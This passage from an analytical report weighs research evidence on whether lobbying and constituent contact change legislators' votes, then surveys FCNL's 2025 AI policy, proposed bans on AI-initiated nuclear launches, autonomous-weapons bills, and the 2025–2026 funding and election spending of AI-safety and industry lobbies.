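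The bunker buster is an exception, since the administration wanted it and lost. In the study, support from committee chairs, senior committee members, or officials of similar rank had a small positive association with winning. David Hobson, the House subcommittee chairman who removed the weapon's funding, was this kind of ally. Support from party leaders and the White House had no consistent association with winning in the simple comparisons, perhaps because both sides often had allies at that level.

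One case in the sample resembles a peace lobby's position. ACT UP, an AIDS group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff, wanted a provision letting African countries use generic drugs without paying the patent holders. The drug companies had more resources, and Congress dropped the provision. President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. Many other citizen groups were on the same side, so nobody can say how much ACT UP contributed.

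### Who gets a meeting

Lobbyists need access to officials before they can persuade them. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested what makes a congressional office agree to a meeting. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, wanted cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet with about a dozen of its local members, in person or by phone.

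Everyone who had agreed to attend had given money to political campaigns. CREDO described them as "local campaign donors" in a randomly chosen third of the emails and as "local constituents" in the rest. The emails were otherwise the same, and CREDO sent one reminder to offices that did not reply.

48% of offices offered the donors a meeting of some kind and 43% offered one to the constituents, a difference that could easily be chance. But the member of Congress or the chief of staff met 12.5% of the donor groups (eight of 64) and only 2.4% of the constituent groups (three of 127). A gap this large would be unlikely if the wording had made no difference, though its exact size is very uncertain.

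The 2.4% figure is discouraging for a lobby that brings voters and clergy instead of donors, but FCNL's own recent record looks better. In the summer of 2026, House members met its local teams on about 17% of the teams' visits, compared with 5% of the meetings that CREDO's constituents obtained and 16% of those its donors obtained. However, FCNL's teams chose which offices to approach, and their total leaves out any office that turned them down. They also had advantages over a stranger sending two emails, such as earlier visits and a letter from local religious leaders. The comparison is at least consistent with the idea that persistence can partly substitute for money.

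We can learn almost nothing about votes from CREDO's campaign. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and some of them had never answered the request for a meeting. The campaign also approached only one party, and its emails described the constituents as the congressman's "base". By contrast, FCNL's hardest task on arms is getting Republicans to listen when they do not think of Quakers as their base.

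### Whether contact changes votes

Other researchers have measured what legislators do after someone contacts them. All the experiments below took place in state legislatures, and the effects are in percentage points.

| Legislature | Contact | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | About three emails from volunteers | Voting for a bill | +20 |
| Michigan | Phone calls from constituents | Voting for a bill | +11 to +12 |
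| Southern lower house, 81 members | Briefing in person by a citizen advocate | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | −1.2 |
| Same house | Same briefing by a legislative staffer | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | +4.0 |
| Northern legislature, 210 members | Research emailed by a college's lobbyist | Tweeting support | −1.4 |
| Same legislature a year later, 206 members | Research emailed and posted by the same lobbyist | Tweeting support | −0.9 |
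| Same legislature in 2018, 196 members | Email from a trade association's president | Tweeting support | 0.0 |

Daniel Bergan ran the New Hampshire experiment, published in 2009, and ran the Michigan one with Richard Cole. Both experiments randomly assigned which legislators would hear from supporters of an upcoming bill. The 20-point figure comes from *Writing Your Representatives*, an online essay in favour of such campaigns. The abstract of the Michigan paper, quoted in Washington Monthly, gives an effect of about 12 points. Bergan (2015) adds in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

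That last detail suggests that the calls did not work by making legislators afraid of losing their seats, since those in close districts should then have responded most. Matsusaka (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing legislators' votes on particular laws with their own constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. Where the two agreed, the evidence mostly suggested that voters had elected someone who already shared their views, and it gave little support to the theory that legislators follow voters to win re-election. A call may simply tell a legislator what constituents think, or make the bill harder to forget.

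If Matsusaka is right, elections probably affect arms policy more than lobbying does, which fits the huge gap between the parties in the MCC office's voting records. That would be awkward for the peace churches, whose charities are not allowed to take sides in elections.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report the other experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They arranged for three real lobbyists to contact randomly chosen legislators between 2016 and 2018. In the southern state, the lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed them face to face on bills to help veterans. They were no more likely than other legislators to cosponsor the bills. In the northern state, the lobbyists sent research on funding for colleges and students and asked legislators to tweet their support. Hardly any did, whether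 or not they had received the research.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of expertise from a lobbyist, because the same information seemed to increase support when a nonpartisan staffer delivered it. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Legislators supported 27% of the bills on which the staffer briefed them, against 16% in the control group, but by chance the staffer was assigned more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so this experiment alone cannot rule out that the staffer also had no effect. An earlier experiment with the same staffer did find an effect.

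The null results have important limits for FCNL. The lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely written, whereas David Hobson's subcommittee could delete a warhead while drafting. In the northern state, the researchers also had to leave out party leaders and, in the last experiment, key committee leaders. In the first two experiments there, they left out party leaders because the lobbyist could not let chance decide whether to lobby them. An arms control lobbyist would spend much of his time on party and committee leaders.

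Camp and colleagues summarize two more results that help distinguish the influence of lobbyists from that of voters. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only if the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner. Congress's gift rules now mostly prevent registered lobbies from buying staff a meal, so a Quaker lobbyist usually could not do the same, even with the budget for it.

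Taken together, the experiments support lobbying by FCNL's volunteers more than lobbying by its paid staff, and FCNL already spends more on organising the volunteers. In a paper on grassroots political action, Lucy Page treats it as established that lobbying by constituents changes what legislators do, but two of the four studies she cites are Bergan's. In *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for education campaigners, 50CAN goes further and promises "clear answers on which advocacy tactics get proven results", but the evidence is much too thin and contradictory to provide them.

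The effects are probably smaller in Congress. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,300 people, so three emails are noticeable, while a member of the US House represents more than 700,000. FCNL's campaign against torture produced as many as 160,000 messages, or about 300 for each member of Congress, which is fewer per constituent than Bergan's three emails. Members of Congress also have party leaders who care how they vote and long records on military questions.

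Camp and colleagues mention a more general reason for doubt, which statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, reporters, donors, lobbyists and callers all try to influence the same vote. They cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects, because legislators' votes would then vary far more than they do. A 12-point effect from a few phone calls may be real for one bill in one year but still be much larger than the typical effect.

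Estimates of what FCNL's lobbying achieved in 1961 depend heavily on which of these results is applied. Its staff interviewed 57 senators before the vote on the disarmament agency's research powers. If each interview raised the chance of a favourable vote by 12 points, as the calls in Michigan did, the interviews gained about seven votes, and two were enough to decide the result. If the interviews had no effect, like the veteran's briefings, they gained none. The briefings are the closer comparison because FCNL's interviewers were mostly lobbyists, not the senators' own voters.

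No experiment has tested what a lobby gains by coming back for decades. The closest evidence comes from the pair of northern experiments in consecutive years. Legislators whom the lobbyist contacted in both years supported 1.2% of his requests, against 2.4% for those he contacted in neither. But each group had only 85 observations, so these percentages represent one tweet and two tweets. It is a reasonable guess, supported by interviews but not by any experiment, that a lobbyist who has been reliable for thirty years has a kind of credibility that a research summary from a college does not.

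### Measuring the effect of protest

Researchers cannot assign protests to districts at random. People protest most where many of their neighbours already agree with them, and legislators from such places would often have voted the protesters' way anyway. A simple comparison of districts with and without protests would therefore exaggerate the effect of protests on votes.

Rainfall can partly separate the effect of a protest from that of local politics. Rain on the day of a national protest keeps crowds small in some towns, whatever their politics. If legislators from dry districts later vote differently from those in wet ones, the protest is a plausible cause. The method suits marches held in hundreds of places on a single day. It would not have worked well for the freeze movement, whose biggest event was one rally in New York.

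Jeffrey Knopf's statistical work on protest was about governments' decisions to seek arms talks, not votes in Congress, so comparing it with the state experiments can't show whether a march or a lobbyist's visit changes more votes.

### Effects too small to detect

An experiment on policy outcomes would need far more cases than arms control has ever produced. As an illustration, suppose that a policy change has a 10% chance of happening without the lobby and a 12% chance with it. A researcher compares cases with and without lobbying. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of cases she needs in each group is:

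(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The first two numbers are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. The two products measure how much outcomes vary by chance, and 0.02 is the effect. Because the effect is squared, detecting a large effect takes far fewer cases. A rise from 10% to 22% would need only about 140 cases in each group.

A lobby that worked on ten decisions a year would take 380 years to reach 3,800, and the researcher would also need 3,800 comparable decisions that the lobby had not worked on. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues. They found no strong effects, which is good evidence against the idea that money routinely buys policy, but they could not have detected an influence of two percentage points.

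Studying individual members instead of whole decisions gives researchers more cases, but still too few to detect a small effect. FCNL could randomly choose half of the House for an extra visit from volunteers and then count cosponsors of a bill. If 10% of the other half cosponsored it, the visits would have to raise that figure by about nine percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would still be worth doing, since FCNL already brings hundreds of volunteers to Washington. But few lobbies would agree to ignore an undecided senator in order to have a control group.

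A second illustration shows why an undetectable effect could still be worth paying for. Suppose that a lobby spends $40 million over ten years trying to cancel a weapons programme that would cost $2 billion. It breaks even in money if:

$40 million ÷ $2,000 million = 0.02

It therefore needs to raise the chance of cancellation by only two percentage points, the same effect that a study would need 3,800 cases per group to detect. FCNL would spend roughly $40 million on all its work in a decade. A lobbyist who cost $1 million over several years and worked against a program like the bunker buster, which had nearly $500 million in planned spending, would break even by raising the chance of cancellation by a fifth of a percentage point.

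This arithmetic shows that a lobby would need only a small effect to repay its costs, but not that any lobby has achieved it. The statistics would look the same if the lobby had no effect. There may also be no saving, because Congress can cancel one weapon and spend the money on another. People who think the weapon would deter a war would count its cancellation as a large loss, while people who think it makes war more likely would count it as a large benefit.

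Most of the saving also goes to people who did not pay for the lobby. Spread over roughly 150 million income tax returns, $2 billion is about $13 per return. Someone who gives $100 to a peace lobby would lose money even if that gift alone had cancelled the weapon, so donors must have a reason for giving other than saving money.

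## What peace church lobbies now do about AI

FCNL adopted an official position on artificial intelligence on 16 November 2025. At the time, it had nobody on staff ready to lobby on AI and did not expect to hire anyone soon. Its known lobbying on AI concerns nuclear weapons, which its staff already worked on. FCNL speaks only for itself, since AFSC, MCC and the Church of the Brethren each set their own policies.

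### A policy without a lobbyist

FCNL (2025) approved two paragraphs on AI for its policy statement, *The World We Seek*. FCNL wants AI products to be clearly identified as such and "subject to all civil and criminal liability". It supports efforts to reduce AI's harm to jobs and incomes. It opposes autonomous AI weapons and AI's "excessive demands on energy, water, and land". It wants federal law to protect children, privacy, intellectual property and democracy, and it expects the people who train AI systems to prevent harmful bias.

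These are mostly goals, which staff would have to turn into positions on bills. FCNL does not specify, for example, whether a model's developer, seller or user should be liable for the harm it causes. Two of the goals also conflict, because FCNL wants AI to be affordable and "universally available" but objects to the electricity and water it uses, which would increase with wider use.

The policy includes one sentence on experts' alarm about whether humans will be able to control autonomous AI systems. FCNL concluded that AI policymaking must be "continuously probing, nimble, anticipatory, and protective", and repeated this in its 2026 report to the regional Quaker bodies. FCNL did not ask for a pause in development, or for licences or compulsory tests for the most capable systems.

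FCNL's Policy Committee went much further in a background document, the *Resource Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee wrote that AI agents would threaten humanity's existence if they became more powerful than people, partly because they lack human values. It gave the example of an AI that develops and releases a virus that kills everyone. It reported that many leading AI researchers put the risk to the human species at 10% or more, but it cited no survey. It also wrote that nobody has shown that AI can be given human values. The committee described the debate among researchers over whether to pause or halt development but did not take a side. It said the issues were complex and needed more nuance than a simple call from FCNL to abolish AI.

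Some Quakers were thinking about this before FCNL was. The committee's reading list includes a 2023 talk on existential threats at the Quaker Institute for the Future, and draft materials from a group there working out how Quakers should respond to AI. *Quakers offer AI concerns* (Hardy, 2025) reports that the Friends World Committee for Consultation, which links Quakers internationally, issued its own statement on the use of AI in November 2025.

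The Policy Committee said that under FCNL's new policy, staff could sign letters on AI and join coalitions, including new interfaith ones. FCNL could also lobby on an important bill without a dedicated lobbyist. It would not normally lobby the states, because it works mainly on Congress. That excludes much AI legislation, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may move faster than Congress.

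FCNL's staff need this permission because they can't speak for Quakers without a text that Quakers have agreed on, and until November 2025 they had no such text on AI as a whole. But signing a coalition letter takes very little effort, so a senator learns very little from it about how much FCNL cares. FCNL has nobody with as much experience on AI as Edward Snyder and David Culp had on arms.

### The priorities for 2027 and 2028

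FCNL added AI to its policy statement but did not make it a legislative priority. In 2025, the Policy Committee told members that it was not proposing AI as a priority for the Congress then sitting. The next opportunity was the 2026 priorities round, when FCNL mentioned AI in the preamble to its August draft but in none of the seven priorities. The final text, published that November, changed the wording around AI but still left it out of the priorities themselves.

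| Subject | August draft | November text |
|---|---|---|
| AI, in the preamble | Consider AI in all of FCNL's work and "address these concerns" | Consider AI's implications for all of FCNL's work |
| New weapons | Address Congress's role in developing "newly emerging weapons" | "Restrict" the development of new weapons |
| Conditions on the work | Depends on opportunities, expertise, leadings and resources | Flexibility to respond to crises and important opportunities |
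| Employment | Living wages and "pathways to meaningful work" | A living wage and "economic opportunity for all" |

The final version is slightly weaker than the draft on AI in general, because FCNL now promises only to consider the implications. But it is stronger on AI weapons, because FCNL now calls for restrictions, whereas in the draft it only raised a concern about Congress's role. A lobbyist who wants to limit an autonomous drone can cite that priority.

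The change in the conditions could also matter. Under the draft, work on the priorities depended partly on "specific expertise", which FCNL lacked on AI. Removing that condition does not give FCNL the expertise, but the final text lets staff act "as Way opens", a Quaker phrase for going ahead when circumstances allow.

Staff can still work on AI under several of the seven priorities. The priority on free and fair elections could cover a bill on deepfakes (fake images, audio or video) of candidates, and the environmental one could cover the electricity data centres use. Job losses fit less clearly under the priority on poverty and wages. A bill to require safety tests for the most powerful AI systems fits none of the seven. FCNL could support such a bill under the policy statement, but that work would compete for staff time with the subjects Quakers chose as priorities.

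The priorities last until the end of 2028, and Congress may well take up AI before then. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' powers. If they succeed, AI bills will be spread across many committees. That might suit FCNL, whose lobbyists already know the committees that handle weapons, immigration and energy, but it would be worse for anyone who wants Congress to consider the risk of losing control of AI as a single subject.

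### Keeping AI out of the launch decision

FCNL lobbied on AI and nuclear weapons before it had an AI policy. Its older commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons gave it enough authority to do so.

The main bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) dates the House version to 26 April 2023 and lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors. The Senate version followed on 1 May with two Democrats, one independent and no Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). AIP records no action on either bill after its introduction, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

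Legis1 lists the bill among those on which FCNL lobbies, but such listings are weak evidence of recent work. The defence authorization bill for fiscal 2025 provides better evidence. In 2024 the House approved Section 1627, which contained the same ban on funding. FCNL's *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) records that FCNL supported it. Negotiators for the two chambers then replaced the ban with a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and that carrying out a president's nuclear decision should require human action. FCNL called the weaker wording a step in the right direction and expected it to stay in the final bill.

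Shawn Adams, a programme assistant on FCNL's nuclear disarmament team in 2024–25, argued for the ban. He wrote that an AI system might mistake a deterrent threat for a sign of imminent attack and recommend striking first. Its training data might include the assumption that a nuclear war can be won. It could also give a president a ready-made decision in a crisis, which might make him feel less responsible for the result. Adams also saw a diplomatic opening, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in late 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

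A funding ban on autonomous launches would deal with only part of this. A human could still approve an attack within minutes because an AI system had misread the radar or drawn up the only plan available. John Tierney, the former congressman who directs the Council for a Livable World, endorsed the bill for "codifying existing Department of Defense policy". It would stop a later administration from changing the rules but would not change how the United States handles its weapons now. A request that narrow can attract Republicans, as the repeal of the Iraq authorizations did.

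The idea came back in 2026 in a stronger form. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Her bill comes closer to addressing the danger that Adams described.

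The defence authorization bill has been stuck since July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. On 14 July the Senate had voted 50–46 to begin debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest over the war with Iran. FCNL also wants that war to end, but the protest delayed another of its causes.

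In early December negotiators were still working on a compromise, and party leaders were considering combining it with a bill to fund the government, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House version is much less specific about military AI, so the negotiators could weaken the ban again. If Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027, it expires. That might not hurt the ban much, because Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate committee's text, is in line to chair that committee in the new Congress.

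FCNL cannot easily endorse the whole defence bill to save the AI ban, because both versions would authorize roughly 28% more for national defence than the year before. It can press negotiators to keep the ban and then oppose the bill, as opponents of military spending often have to do.

If the ban becomes law, FCNL will have asked for something like it at least two years beforehand, but it would be hard to argue that Congress acted because of FCNL. Liang attributes the Senate's interest to unease over the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic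 Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also ties the Senate draft to that dispute. The dispute probably won over more senators than a Quaker article could.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are systems that can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. FCNL opposes them in two places in its policy statement. It rejects them outright in the AI section, and in a separate clause on drones, cyberattacks and other new technology, it opposes using any technology "for coercion, violence, or lethal attacks". In that clause it also calls for "clear oversight and accountability" for these weapons, which gives staff a basis for supporting limits on weapons that FCNL would prefer did not exist.

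They will need it, because Congress is not considering a general ban. Reed wrote his bill with Senator Chris Coons of Delaware. According to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons's office, the bill would direct the Pentagon to "maximize use of AI and autonomous capabilities", but would also require that operators be able to monitor a system, notice when it behaves in unintended ways and switch it off.

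The Senate committee adopted most of this. Its draft would also require the Pentagon to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets and to collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work against realistic opponents, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

This leaves FCNL with an uncomfortable choice. Supporting the safeguards helps pass a law that directs the military to use more AI, but if FCNL stays out, others will settle the safeguards without it. The MCC office faced a similar choice over arms transfers.

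A House bill from July 2026 would be easier for a pacifist to support. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would require meaningful human oversight of any intentionally lethal strike. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists the Council for a Livable World, the veterans' group Common Defense, and Win Without War as supporters. The list is only a selection, so FCNL may also have supported the bill, though it is not named.

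Religious leaders have addressed the same question through Americans for Responsible Innovation, a secular nonprofit that works on AI policy. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* describes a letter, published by the group, that 20 of them sent to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The signatories argued that a decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine" and that the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" was too vague. The Senate committee's draft uses the same phrase but adds requirements that make the standard more specific.

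Americans for Responsible Innovation paired the letter with its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The alternative offered was to leave those decisions entirely to AI, which hardly anyone proposes, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a real bill.

Twenty signatures is far fewer than the 600 or more on the peace letter that FCNL's local teams circulated in 2026. The teams could presumably circulate a similar letter for a bill on autonomous weapons, and FCNL would not need new staff in Washington.

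### First steps by larger churches

The National Council of Churches, whose 37 member denominations have about 30 million people, has only begun to discuss AI. Its leaders met in Philadelphia in October 2026, where they adopted statements on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting rights, and discussed AI over breakfast with technology experts and academics. According to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), the council plans a longer gathering in early 2027 to decide how its members might work together and what guidance to offer.

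The US Catholic bishops are further along. In June 2025 the chairmen of several of their committees sent Congress principles and recommendations on AI, which USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025) summarizes as a call for regulation based on ethical principles. The bishops have since set up an AI task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, in Silicon Valley. Angelus News' *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan* reports that in November 2026 he told the other bishops the task force would cover training for church leaders, AI in Catholic schools, public policy, contact with technology companies, and theology.

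Only one of those five areas is lobbying, but the bishops already have a government relations team in Washington to do it. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, so bishops can cite the pope when they raise the subject with Catholic senators, while Quakers have no equivalent authority to cite. Cantú acknowledged that some people, including bishops, fear that AI threatens humanity's existence, but he spoke of the moment mainly as an opportunity for the church.

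He compared it to 1891, when Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial labour that "ultimately led to concrete results" such as minimum wage laws and limits on child labour. This is a church's account of its own influence and needs the same caution as FCNL's. The federal minimum wage came 47 years after the encyclical, in 1938, and the unions and the Depression were major causes.

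## Whether AI safety could sustain a similar lobby

Secular groups that worry about AI's dangers have moved faster than the churches, and several already lobby Congress. They have plenty of legislation to work on. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027. But the groups are young, and one of the most ambitious closed after two years. Peace church donors have paid for lobbyists through decades of lost votes, and it is unclear who would do the same for AI safety.

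### An AI lobby that closed

The Center for AI Policy was the AI group most like FCNL. It was also a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without a cap, and it openly asked Congress for strict laws on the most advanced systems. Its main proposal would have required private safety audits and let a small government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center in June 2023. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that it had never had more than ten full-time staff and had averaged about six. The staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years.

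While appealing for donations, Green-Lowe said that three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills. None of the bills passed, and he would not name the offices, so outsiders can't check the claim. It would be easier to check his statement that the Center was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which terrorists might use to make a weapon. If he was right, the Center was doing work nobody else would have done, much as David Culp may have done for FCNL on nuclear weapons.

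The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, and its staff gave lack of funding as the reason in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Green-Lowe thought donors worried about AI spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. The Center had also hired too quickly, and many of the original volunteers left soon after the first professionals arrived. A donor could reasonably have decided the money would do more good elsewhere, but the Center relied on so few donors that their decisions were enough to close it. FCNL has reserves and many other people to ask when gifts fall.

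Green-Lowe addressed his appeal mainly to effective altruists, who try to work out where money does the most good. Donors who think this way will keep asking whether another project would do better. That is sensible when choosing a charity, but it makes it hard to keep a lobby open through ten years of defeats.

### The groups still lobbying

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has reported $2.81 million of federal lobbying since April 2024, or about $1.4 million a year, according to Legis1. Its spending has grown quickly from only $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). ARI had paid three outside lobbying firms $980,000 by the time it hired a fourth in January 2026. The fourth firm's two lobbyists were new to federal lobbying and had never worked in Congress, so ARI presumably hired them for their knowledge of AI. ARI also has a political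 action committee (ARI PAC, 2026), which the tax code forbids charities like MCC and AFSC from having.

Encode, which began as a student campaign, is much smaller. For April to June 2025, Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 of lobbying and two lobbyists, neither of whom listed an earlier government job. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* counts $90,000 across three filings. Lobbying filings do not have to name donors or give an organisation's whole budget, so they don't establish who funds Encode or ARI.

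ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) gives a Washington address and lists donations as its main source of money. The group reported no spending and no staff time on German lobbying in 2025. These figures do not cover its work in Washington or in London, where it began.

The Alliance for Secure AI has gone to court as well as to Congress. Together with the consumer group Public Citizen and two other groups, it sued five AI companies in California to freeze development of the most advanced systems, according to a statement on Common Dreams. A court could order a freeze without the 60 Senate votes a bill would need. But the suit relies on a state law against unfair competition, and using that law to freeze an entire industry would be extraordinary.

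A fifth group, AI Policy Network, has bought some of the access that Edward Snyder spent decades earning. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* records $130,000 across four filings and one outside firm. A *Lobbying Report* for April to June 2026, probably the group's own given the similar wording, lists seven lobbyists, two of them former congressmen. They lobbied on "uncontrolled superintelligence" and on funding for research into controlling AI. Former congressmen can get a meeting on their first day as lobbyists, but the group loses their contacts when the contract ends.

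None of these groups can show that it changed a federal law. ARI and Encode both lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. But the Senate passed the bill before Encode's lobbying registration took effect on 1 March, and the first lady supported it.

Both groups also lobbied on the tax and spending act of July 2025, which at one stage would have stopped states from regulating AI. Encode's filing names that provision. According to AIP's *The Week of Nov 24, 2025* (2025), it was "overwhelmingly voted down" before the act passed. The groups acted in time and got the result they wanted, but the lopsided vote makes it unlikely that either was needed. Like the churches that opposed universal military training, they had allies in both parties and only had to block a proposal.

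Encode has a better claim in California, where it was an official outside sponsor of SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. Sponsors there often help write a bill and find support for it, so the legislature had recognised Encode's part. But the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had been working on AI safety legislation for some time and would probably have found another sponsor.

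### Industry lobbying and election money

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). They earned another $53 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Oprysko, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, 2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. But it counted anyone whose filing mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so many may have spent little time on AI.

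POGO says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' own filings total only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but these would not change the sum. POGO may have included reports from the companies' outside firms. Adding the half-year figure in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings Anthropic's spending alone to $5.6 million in nine months, more than FCNL spends on everything in a year.

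Peace lobbies, however, have always faced rich opponents. According to Legis1's ranking of 2025 lobbying, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent $78.7 million across all subjects, while four large arms makers, Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics, RTX and Boeing, spent $63.5 million. In the study of 98 federal issues by Baumgartner and colleagues, richer sides won no more often than poorer ones. The imbalance of money would therefore not be enough to explain an AI safety lobby's failure.

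Election money was much less one-sided. In the 2026 elections, two large networks of super PACs (groups that can spend without limit on campaigns) backed opposite sides. In October, POGO quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was wrong about these elections. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news report.

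| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m | Anthropic, $40m |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law | $8m against him | $15m for him |

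*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts only the campaign spending that groups must report to the election regulator. By that count, pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million, while groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed industry-backed candidates spent $44.4 million. Early in the year, the pro-industry side had seemed likely to spend more. Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million, and Meta had set aside another $65 million for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

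The results don't prove that the money worked. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats and lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Populist anti-industry groups mostly opposed Republicans during a Democratic wave, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave. Public First spent $15 million on Bores, who lost. That amount would have paid for all of FCNL's work for nearly four years.

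Industry may also need its money to achieve less, since it can win by stopping bills. A spokesman for Leading the Future noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that has helped elect 41 members does not need all of them to agree with it to delay or weaken a bill.

### Donors, believers and voters

FCNL's supporters mostly believed in its cause before anyone asked them for money. Quaker and Mennonite communities teach pacifism to their children. AI safety's closest equivalent is effective altruism, which has student groups and shared convictions. But most of its members joined as adults, and it is too young to have passed its beliefs to a second generation.

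Effective altruism is also a political target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". SANE once lost many of its members because of similar attacks. Critics can dismiss a Quaker lobbyist as naive about war, but it's harder for them to portray his church as a recent invention of wealthy donors.

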